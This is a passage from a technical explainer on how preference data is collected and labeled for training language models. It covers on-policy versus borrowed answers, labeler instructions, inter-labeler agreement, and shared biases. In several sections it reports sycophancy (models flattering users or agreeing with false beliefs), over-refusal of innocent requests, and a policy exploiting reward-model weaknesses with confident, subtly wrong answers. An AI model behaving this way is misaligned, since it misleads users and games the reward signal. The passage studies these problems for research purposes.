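In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) kept the training method fixed and changed only the source of the answers. They trained two models with DPO on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many models. They took the off-policy pairs from the dataset and sampled answers from the starting model for the on-policy pairs. A reward model labeled both sets.

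For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the better source depended on the task. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, with a language model as the judge:

| Task | Advantage of the model's own answers |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Overall, training on the model's own answers gave a win rate of 27.3%, slightly below the 27.9% for the dataset's answers. An equal mixture of the two, with the same total number of pairs, reached 29.4%. The second model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, gained more from mixing. Its win rate was 20.6% with the mixture, compared with 15.2% for its own answers and 14.2% for the dataset's. An equal mixture was the best of the ratios the researchers tried, and mixing also did best on a second dataset.

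The two negative differences in the table are small, and Li and Khashabi caution that they couldn't test every combination of settings. But if the pattern holds, it weakens the case for constantly collecting new human comparisons, because the model's own answers helped most on tasks where a program can often check the answers, while answers from other sources did at least as well on tasks where developers need human judgment.

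The quality of the borrowed answers also mattered. Li and Khashabi trained on subsets containing a tenth to half of the pairs in UltraFeedback. Choosing the pairs with the highest reward scores generally worked better than choosing those the starting model was most likely to have written.

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best source of answers changes during training. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using each model's own answers and UltraFeedback answers in every order. PairRM, a small model that compares answers, supplied all the labels. The table gives length-corrected win rates on the same benchmark that Li and Khashabi used.

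| Source of the answers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Borrowed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Borrowed, then borrowed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Borrowed, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then borrowed | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

In the first round of training, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from answers from other sources. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from the others. But after a round on answers from other sources, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own answers as from more of the others. Phi-2, the smallest of the three models, hardly improved with either kind.

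Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. At first, a model needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and its own answers don't vary enough in the right ways. Once it can write good answers, it benefits more from high-quality pairs close to its own writing. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's preference training before the experiment, so it makes sense that it started in the second stage. Phi-2 provides weaker evidence for the explanation, since its results changed by less than 2 points in every round.

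Sun and colleagues found a large advantage for Llama's own answers, while Li and Khashabi found almost none overall, although both used prompts from the same dataset and closely related versions of the model. The two studies used different models to label the pairs, which may matter as much as the source of the answers.

### Pairs that give the answer away

Answers that don't come from the model being trained can cause a particular problem in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. They built the preference pairs in several ways, then tested the trained models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. GPT-4o judged how harmful the answers were.

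The safest models trained only on their own answers, from which a reward model picked the best and worst. Having the reward model pick from the pooled answers of 6 or 11 models gave worse results. The worst method automatically preferred an answer from GPT-4o, from a larger model or from a person over the model's own.

Wang and colleagues found that a very simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from those of the model being trained. When the model was trained on pairs with one answer from each, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. The model had apparently learned to recognize GPT-4o's style, which let it separate every chosen answer from every rejected one without learning anything about safety.

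This counts more against pairs in which one source always wins than against borrowed text in general. When labelers compare answers from two models and either can win, style alone won't predict the choice. The pools, where either source could win, did better than the automatic pairs but still worse than the model's own answers.

The effect also seems specific to safety. When Wang and colleagues used general prompts and tested knowledge and common sense, each model's average score varied by at most about 2 percentage points between the different ways of building the pairs.

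### Different meanings of on-policy

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared:

| Study | On-policy answers | Alternative | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | New samples throughout training | A fixed dataset close to the starting model | Models trained on human comparisons |
| Tajwar and colleagues | New samples throughout training | Older samples from the same model | Formulas and reward models |
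| Li and Khashabi | Samples from the starting model | Answers from many other models | A reward model |
| Sun and colleagues | New samples for each round | Answers from many other models | PairRM |
| Wang and colleagues | Samples from the starting model | Answers from stronger models, similar models or people | A reward model, or a rule that one source wins |

What Li and Khashabi call on-policy training is close to what Tang and colleagues call offline, since the answers stay fixed while the model changes. The first two studies mostly show that a model's recent answers are better than its old ones. The other three compare a model's own answers with those from other sources. The two sets of findings can both be true, since a weak model may gain from a stronger model's answers and still gain more from its new answers than from its old ones.

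The last column shows a more serious limitation. Wang and colleagues included human-labeled pairs as a baseline, but none of the five studies compared training on human judgments of the policy's new outputs with training on older human labels. OpenAI's 2019 test of live labeling and Anthropic's controlled test of mixed tranches did use human judgments, and both favored newer outputs, though each had few training runs. Model judges make experiments cheap and repeatable, but they give consistent answers on pairs where people would disagree or get tired, so these studies can't show how much of the benefit would remain with noisy human labels.

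### When a model's samples are too alike

Comparing only the current model's outputs also has a drawback. Suppose the policy in the worked example keeps training until 99% of its answers use numbered steps. Of 10,000 new comparisons, about 9,800 would be between two answers with numbered steps, and only about 198 would compare that style with another. The labels could help the model write better steps, but they would provide little evidence about whether people wanted steps at all.

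Two samples can also be so similar that the choice between them is nearly random. A labeler who sees the same advice in slightly different words still has to pick one. The reward model then learns only that the two should get about the same score.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) studies what happens to preferences that differ between people when the compared replies are too similar. It gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, labelers rarely get to choose between the two, so collecting more labels does little to reveal the difference.

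The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies, three of them selected to express different values. One set of prompts contrasted secular values with traditional ones, and another contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security. Choices varied widely within each country.

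The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, almost all the models leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, at least one reply was traditional only 15% of the time on average, and at least one emphasized security 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values, because replies can differ in wording and still express the same values.

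Zhang and colleagues' solution was to ask one model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction named no particular values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60% and the share with a security-minded reply to 53%.

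They also tested whether models could learn from the more varied replies. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations about values and other topics, and compared three sets of candidate replies:

- ordinary samples from one Llama model
- PRISM's original replies, from 21 models
- replies that the Llama model had written together to be diverse

GPT-4o picked whichever reply better expressed a given value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained models on those choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies expressed the value more than the original model's did. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat the original close to half the time, so they had learned almost nothing, while models trained on the third set beat it about 70–90% of the time. Using replies from 21 models hadn't solved the problem, because the models all tended toward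 the same values.

Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four replies. In the first turn of a conversation, the model wrote three of them together, and the fourth was its ordinary reply. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on the same choice. People made these comparisons, but the learning test above relied on GPT-4o as the judge. That test therefore shows that varied candidates make a value learnable when a judge applies it consistently, which is easier than learning from a mixed group of people.

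Forcing variety can also lower quality. When Li and Khashabi repeatedly prompted a model for a different answer, training on the results gave a win rate of 21.4%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary samples. The reward model also gave the varied answers lower scores. Li and Khashabi were measuring whether answers improved overall, while Zhang and colleagues were measuring whether they could detect preferences that ordinary samples would miss.

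Replies written to be diverse are also less on-policy, even though they come from the same model, because it would rarely write them without the special instruction. A developer who wants to learn about uncommon preferences has to accept compared answers that differ somewhat from the model's usual ones. Including one ordinary reply, as Meta did, keeps part of each comparison close to what users will see.

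### When older or borrowed comparisons are enough

Existing comparisons are a reasonable choice for a first round of training, as in Meta's work on Llama 2, especially for a weak model whose own answers are rarely good. In later rounds, they work better mixed with comparisons of the model's own outputs than as a replacement for them. The reward model should start from the same model as the policy, or a closely related one, even if other models wrote the answers it learns from.

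Old comparisons also stay useful longer when training changes the model only slightly. If the starting model already writes the desired kind of answer fairly often, the old samples will include many such answers. That may be why labels collected in advance were enough for OpenAI's 2019 style tasks but not for its summarization tasks.

The case for new labels is strongest when the policy has moved far from the model that wrote the old answers, or when a once-rare kind of answer has become common. To check for this, a developer can have labelers judge a few hundred pairs from the current policy and measure how often the reward model matches their judgments. With 500 pairs and agreement near 70%, the estimate is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Some decline in agreement is normal as answers improve, so it helps to have several people judge each pair. If people still agree with one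 another but the reward model no longer matches their judgments, the old comparisons are no longer enough.

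## What exactly is a labeler shown and asked?

A labeler on OpenAI's InstructGPT project saw a web page with a prompt, such as a request to summarize a news article about parrots, and one of the model's outputs. The labeler scored the output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. After rating every output, the labeler sorted them into columns from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to put two outputs in the same column if they seemed about equally good.

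OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings, after dropping ties. It used the scores and yes-or-no answers to evaluate its models.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Most later projects showed the labeler two completions and asked which was better and by how much. Lambert gives two common scales. A 5-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. An 8-point scale, which Anthropic used, has no midpoint, so the labeler has to prefer one completion.

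Developers leave out the tie option because labelers can easily use it to avoid a decision. But a tie also suggests that the two answers deserve the same score. A forced choice preserves some of that information, because labels that split about evenly keep the gap between the two scores small. If developers allow ties and then discard them, the reward model isn't trained on those pairs.

Workers could in effect record a tie on Anthropic's scale, because Bai and colleagues told them to pick a button near the middle when two replies were equally helpful or both had serious problems. The researchers then left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

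### From several grades to one winner

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open Nvidia dataset that shows how much information this reduction removes. Three to five labelers judged each pair of responses. Each labeler rated both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then graded their preference from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, and wrote a reason for the grade. Labelers could also mark both responses as invalid.

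For each pair, Nvidia kept the three grades closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. It discarded the pair if those three grades were more than two points apart. The third and fourth rows below are the researchers' own examples, and the first two are made up for comparison:

| Labelers' grades | Three closest grades | Average | Training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, −2 | −3, −3, −2 | −2.67, rounded to −3 | Response 1 chosen |
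| −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | Response 1 chosen |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | −0.33, rounded to 0 | None |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Not used | None, because the grades are 4 points apart |

With ordinary chosen/rejected training, the first two rows become identical records, although one answer was far better in the first and only slightly better in the second. The third row is dropped, although a majority vote would have kept it because two of the three labelers preferred response 1.

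The rule about distant grades removed 10% of the pairs. Another 22% of the remaining 9,125 rounded to zero, which left 7,118 for training.

### What the extra answers add

Wang and colleagues tested whether using the strength of each preference improves a reward model. One method multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, much like showing the model a "much better" pair three times. Another, taken from Llama 2, required a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the labeler's preference was stronger. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7. Models trained with the required gap and with a plain loss that ignored preference strength both scored 91.5.

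A model trained only to predict the helpfulness ratings did slightly better than any of these, at 93.0. The best score, 93.7, came from further training the ratings model on the choices with the multiplied loss. These differences are small, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* later stopped using RewardBench because the best models were scoring above 95% and the formatting of some questions gave away the answer.

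Ratings also take less work to collect when a prompt has many completions. Rating each one separately adds one task per completion, as *HelpSteer* (2023) points out, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of completions. Ranking them all at once, as OpenAI did, avoids most of the extra work of comparing pairs. But ratings are coarse. When two answers in the 2024 dataset had the same helpfulness rating, the averaged grades still favored one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also got poor results in early experiments when they turned ratings into pairs.

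The written reasons didn't improve training. A model that learned to write a reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one that learned to give only its choice scored 90.0. The reasons still help people understand a label. For example, if a labeler wrote that they rejected an answer because it made a false claim, a researcher can check the claim.

#### Edited answers

A labeler can also edit an answer. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic offered this option to their Upwork workers late in the project, and it affected less than 10% of the data from that period. When a worker edited a reply, they stored the edit as better than the original and didn't keep the worker's choice between the two model replies. For Llama 3, Meta later kept the edit and both model replies, ranked in order of preference.

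An edit shows exactly what the labeler wanted changed, because the rest of the text stays the same, but it takes more work. Since the edited version is always labeled as preferred, a reward model could also learn to favor signs of human writing, though an edited answer has fewer of them than one written entirely by a person.

### Which two answers to show

The developer also decides where the two answers come from, and each option has a drawback:

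- **One model, sampled twice.** Both answers resemble what the policy writes, but they may differ only in wording. Raising the temperature makes them less alike. It also produces odd mistakes that the model would rarely make at its normal setting, and labels may then teach the reward model mainly to avoid those mistakes.
- **Two models or two versions of one model.** These answers tend to differ in more substantial ways, but if one model nearly always wins, its style alone predicts the label.
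- **A model's answer and a person's.** Labelers in OpenAI's summarization project agreed most often on these pairs. The reward model can learn to recognize the human text, which doesn't help it choose between two answers from the policy.

Pairs that are easy to judge produce less noisy labels, but they often change the reward model little. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the size of the correction from a label is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. The correction is 0.05 if the model gave the chosen answer a 95% chance, and 0.5 if it gave the two answers equal chances.

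Not every close pair is useful, because if people would also split evenly between the two answers, the large corrections point in opposite directions and cancel out. The most useful pairs are the ones on which people agree but the reward model is unsure or wrong. Lambert shows two ChatGPT replies to one of his own requests that were so similar in content that either choice would have been mostly noise.

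A reward model trained without human-written text can also misjudge such text. Anthropic trained its reward models only on comparisons of model replies, then tested them on pairs written by its researchers. In one pair, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One reply is an admission of not knowing, and the other is a polished explanation with several errors, including the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the polished reply much higher. Bai and colleagues suspected that it failed because the text was unlike the model-written replies in its training data. A policy that learned to write confident, subtly wrong explanations could exploit the same weakness.

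### How OpenAI told labelers to resolve conflicts

Labelers also need instructions on what counts as better, which developers rarely release. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and links to it from his lecture page.

The published version defines three qualities. A *helpful* output follows the user's intention, which includes not rambling and answering the question the user meant to ask. A *truthful* output is accurate and doesn't mislead, so a summary shouldn't add details, and an answer to a question with a false premise should correct the premise. A *harmless* output doesn't hurt people or damage property, the environment or institutions.

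For most tasks, labelers had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could favor the more helpful output only if it met three conditions:

1. It was much more helpful than the other.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task wasn't in a high-stakes area, such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One answer gives a method that works but misstates the technique's age, and the other is accurate but only suggests calling a cleaner. The labeler should prefer the first answer. If the question were about mixing two medicines, a similarly small error would count against the more helpful answer.

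If both outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers had to decide which was more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to pick the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them.

OpenAI wrote this version for the final evaluations. For the training data, it had told labelers to put helpfulness first. If a user asks how to hide income from the tax office, and one reply gives detailed advice while the other declines, the training rule favors the advice and the evaluation rule would usually favor declining, so the same labeler could record opposite preferences.

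Ouyang and colleagues said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They still trained on helpfulness because teaching a model to refuse raised difficult design questions. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

The researchers also changed the questions as they learned what labelers could answer. At first, they asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but labelers had to guess too much about how a customer might use the output. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made the task clear.

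### Leaving the judgment to labelers

Other developers gave labelers much more freedom. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defines "helpful" as whatever the labeler personally finds more useful. The main text is about a page long. Labelers marked their preference on a slider from 1 to 8, using 4 or 5 for near-ties. They could look up an unfamiliar topic or skip the task. Lambert based part of the document on OpenAI's instructions but left out the rules for weighing one quality against another.

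Bai and colleagues relied on workers' intuitions because they expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. Detailed instructions can replace those intuitions with the developer's own opinions, in which case the labels reveal less about what people like.

Intuition works badly for errors that a reader doesn't notice. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In expanded instructions, Anthropic warned them that the model had no internet access and often invented websites. In one example, a user asked what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. An exact price was a terrible reply, because the model couldn't have known it. Saying that it couldn't search the internet was good, and adding a rough estimate was better.

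The two approaches are hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic also differed in their workers, prompts and models. The choice between them depends partly on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to know which tone people enjoy needs rules less than one who wants labelers to penalize invented facts.

### Nvidia's detailed rules

Nvidia specified both what labelers should value and how strong their preferences should be. For the 2024 dataset, it ranked the criteria in this order:

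1. following the instructions in the prompt
2. factual correctness
3. formatting
4. clarity

The grode depended on how the two answers differed. "Slightly better" was for answers equal on the first two criteria. "Much better" applied when one answer was correct and the other wasn't, or when only one followed all the instructions. In one of Nvidia's examples, the user wants a list of ways to increase oxygen, marked with lowercase letters. One answer uses capitals and wrongly includes exercise, so the other is much better. In another example, both answers give the wrong time in Singapore, and labelers should reject both.

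HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 dataset with answers from 17 models, contains 40,476 comparisons on the same scale. General requests make up 46% of the data, coding 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%. Labelers had to explain each preference in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but couldn't use language models.

Under the revised guidelines, labelers were to put overall helpfulness first and weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. For example, if a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names the right winner but gives the wrong date and city is better than one that gets only the winner wrong.

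Nvidia mostly avoided OpenAI's conflict between helping and preventing harm by removing the prompts that cause it. Labelers skipped requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, even when the user had an innocent purpose such as writing a novel. This makes the labels easier to define, but a reward model trained on them gets little direct evidence about when to refuse.

Under both sets of guidelines, labelers who thought two answers were tied had to rate the shorter one slightly better. This makes forced choices consistent, but it can also turn a tie into an apparent preference. If three labelers see no difference and follow the rule, they all choose the shorter answer and the pair goes into training as a real preference, whereas if they had guessed, their grades would often have canceled out and rounded to zero.

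Even detailed guidelines didn't produce uniform grades. Labelers from Scale AI, who graded the English-language subsets, most often rated one answer "better" than the other. Grades for other languages, from a company called Translated, clustered near the middle of the scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the two companies may have trained their labelers differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the answers closer in quality. If training was the cause, a 2 from one company doesn't mean the same as a 2 from the other, which is a reason to record only which answer was preferred and not by how much.

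### Judging a reply within a conversation

In a conversation, the labeler judges how well a reply fits what came before and whether it will help with what comes next. A clarifying question may be better than an immediate answer. Nvidia told labelers to assume that the conversation could continue, while Anthropic warned its workers against rewarding questions that only prolonged it. For example, if someone asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, asking for more details about the pets is friendly but unnecessary.

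Anthropic collected a judgment at every turn. Its reward models predicted workers' choices slightly better on the first turn than on later turns, where accuracy stayed nearly constant.

Judging every turn in a conversation yields more data, but the comparisons share much of their text, and a conversation with ten judged turns can count ten times as much as a single question. Lambert warns that developers need to split conversations carefully to avoid biasing the data. During training, developers treat the earlier turns as context and calculate the loss only on the new reply.

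Nvidia asked labelers to judge only the last reply in a conversation. It had replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with other models' text, so a user's follow-up might no longer make sense. For example, a user might have written "shorten the second paragraph" about a ChatGPT reply whose replacement has only one paragraph. Nvidia told labelers to judge how well the final reply handled any such confusion.

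### Should the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers?

Lambert raises this question and credits John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of PPO, with inspiring it. The concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. Suppose a labeler believes that coffee stunts growth and asks how to keep a teenager from drinking it. One reply corrects the belief, while the other accepts it and offers tips. The labeler may prefer the second because it agrees with them, but someone else would have less reason to favor it.

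The person who wrote a prompt knows what it meant, but OpenAI's labelers mostly judged answers to prompts written by customers. They marked about 8% of the training prompts used for comparisons as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer the user's intention and skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but acknowledged that labelers could still misread what the user wanted.

Using different people also makes live conversation impractical, since the prompt writer would have to wait for someone else's choice before continuing. Anthropic and Meta had the same person write prompts and choose between answers. OpenAI and Nvidia separated the two jobs, which let them gather prompts and generate answers before labeling began.

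Lambert treats the question as open. A developer could test it by having prompt writers and other labelers judge the same pairs, including some where one reply agrees with a false belief stated in the prompt. The test would need people with real questions, because hired labelers often invent their requests and may have no belief to defend or clear idea of what they wanted.

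## How reliable are the labels, and what do they get wrong?

Two careful people often prefer different answers. They disagree most when the answers are close in quality, as two samples from one model usually are, because the same knowledge and tendencies shape both. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the model that person rated highest then wrote two replies to each later message. These later replies were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and their scores were closer together.

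Anthropic and Meta both found that the pairs also get harder to judge as the model improves. This is probably because a better model writes fewer obviously bad answers.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement in OpenAI's summarization project ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on both the skill of the labelers and the difficulty of the pairs. The researchers' agreement with one another is a cleaner measure of difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues report that they agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from one trained policy, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one. Agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other. Some of the disagreement must therefore have come from details that one reader noticed and another missed, although people also persuade each other in discussion.

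A simple model turns agreement into accuracy. Assume that every pair has a better answer and that each judge finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1−q)²

Labelers on the project agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that a label was right with probability q ≈ 0.83, so about one in six was wrong. A majority vote of three labelers is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1−q), or about 92%. That vote should match a fourth labeler 78% of the time, because 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78.

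| Pairs | Two judges agree | Chance that one judge is right, under the model | Chance that a majority of three is right, under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two varied samples from one trained policy, judged by researchers | 65% | 77% | 87% |
| The whole training set, judged by labelers | 72% | 83% | 92% |
| A model's summary and a human-written one, judged by researchers | 80% | 89% | 96% |

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. That is close to the prediction, although they compared the majority with researchers rather than with a fourth labeler.

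The measured rise suggests that many wrong labels were slips that other judges could correct. Suppose instead that 44% of pairs were so clear that everyone made the same choice, and people chose at random on the other 56%. Two judges would again agree 72% of the time, but three judges would match a fourth no better than one would, because a majority vote among people choosing at random is also random.

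Some pairs do fit the second model, though. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the same dataset, each with 22 votes. All 22 votes went to one summary of a post about dating a married man, while the votes on two summaries of a post about a road trip split 11 to 11. If every judge had an 83% chance of being right on every pair, an even split would occur about three times in 10,000. A developer who buys more votes on the road trip pair learns only that the two summaries deserve about the same score.

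### Why developers usually buy one label per pair

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison, even though a majority of three is more accurate, because they wanted to get through as many comparisons as possible. The simple model supports that choice. By the standard measure in information theory, a single label that is right 83% of the time carries about 0.35 bits of information about which answer is better, and a majority label that is right 92% of the time carries about 0.61. The majority label takes three times as many judgments and provides less than twice the information. A developer who can collect 30,000 judgments gets more information from judging 30,000 pairs once than from judging 10,000 pairs three times, and the larger set also covers more prompts and more kinds of mistakes.

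If the labels in a test set are right 83% of the time, a perfect reward model would match only 83% of them. Reward models that match people's choices about 70% of the time are therefore better than they look, and small differences between them are hard to see. Collecting more votes on each comparison raises the highest match rate a reward model can reach. Stiennon and colleagues raised it by using only the labels that people were more confident about when choosing between reward models. For each labeler, they set the cutoff at the confidence level above which that person's choices should match a researcher's 80% of the time.

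Applying the same filter to the training data made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with researchers didn't help either. Labels that labelers were unsure about are still right more often than wrong, and they tend to fall on close pairs, the kind a trained policy produces most.

Gooding and Mansoor tested what happens when a reward model is trained on only easy or only hard pairs. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, using only comparisons that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement similar to the original data, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then checked how well its scores tracked experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means no relationship.

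| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on a spread of agreement also predicted people's choices best on a separate random sample of comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement did worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model learns obvious qualities from pairs with high agreement and subtler ones from closer pairs. Their results show that contested pairs are poor training data on their own, since the label on an 11–11 pair is close to random. The evidence for mixing levels of agreement is weaker. They report that the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the designed one, yet the two scored 0.69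 and 0.35 on factual consistency. A gap that large between such similar sets suggests that chance strongly affected these figures.

### When labelers make the same mistake

Everything so far assumes that labelers err independently. When they share a bias, majority voting makes the labels worse. If 60% of labelers wrongly prefer the longer of two answers, a majority of three will prefer it 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will prefer it 85% of the time. High agreement doesn't reveal a shared bias. In OpenAI's 2019 project, labelers who rewarded copied sentences agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the researchers.

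#### Length

The best-studied tendency that labelers share is a preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, collected for OpenAI's WebGPT, and found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. This preference is slight and may be partly justified, since a longer answer can contain more information.

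The scores from the reward model trained on these comparisons depended much more on length. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, although the model predicted people's choices correctly only 61.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small group of easy examples. In most training pairs, the model could barely distinguish between the two answers. When it was confident, it usually preferred the longer answer, including in most of its confident mistakes.

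Training a policy against that reward model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. But on a set of technical questions labeled by forum votes, about half of the gain remained.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, so reinforcement learning on human labels achieved little more than rewarding length alone. The judges' bias toward longer answers doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers were even longer but won only 48% of the time. The researchers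 suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and padding, so the model wrote more by adding description.

#### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for similar patterns in 2,500 answer pairs from a collection that many open reward models are trained on. When only one answer contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

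Answers with lists may also be better in other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled test. A language model rewrote answers to add one feature at a time: extra length, a list, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models gave higher scores to answers that had them (+0.36).

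Reward models and people disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, where the models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half the pairs. On lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. The preference for lists therefore comes from the labels. The reward models' preference for jargon seems to come mostly from training, which turned a small imbalance in the data into a consistent one, so more careful labeling would do little to reduce it.

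#### Flattery

Many researchers have blamed labelers for sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict which reply people chose. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

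Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

A weakness of this test is that agreement is often right. If a user correctly says that water expands when it freezes, a good reply agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They had a language model grade how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. (In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three people 92% of the time.) The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

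| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two replies agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. These results weaken the idea that labelers generally reward flattery, but the Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large. An Arena user who describes a quarrel may really have had it, which would give them more reason than a paid worker to want support.

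Labels that reward agreement for good reasons can still cause harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, a model may learn that agreeing is rewarded in general. They recommend checking how often the labels favor agreement for each kind of claim and reweighting the data before training.

### Correcting shared errors

Developers can remove some of these biases after collecting the labels, but doing so often has drawbacks. The most direct way to remove length bias is to discard pairs until longer answers win as often as they lose. When Singhal and colleagues did this to the WebGPT comparisons, the correlation between length and the reward model's score fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But without length to learn from, the model learned almost nothing, and its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

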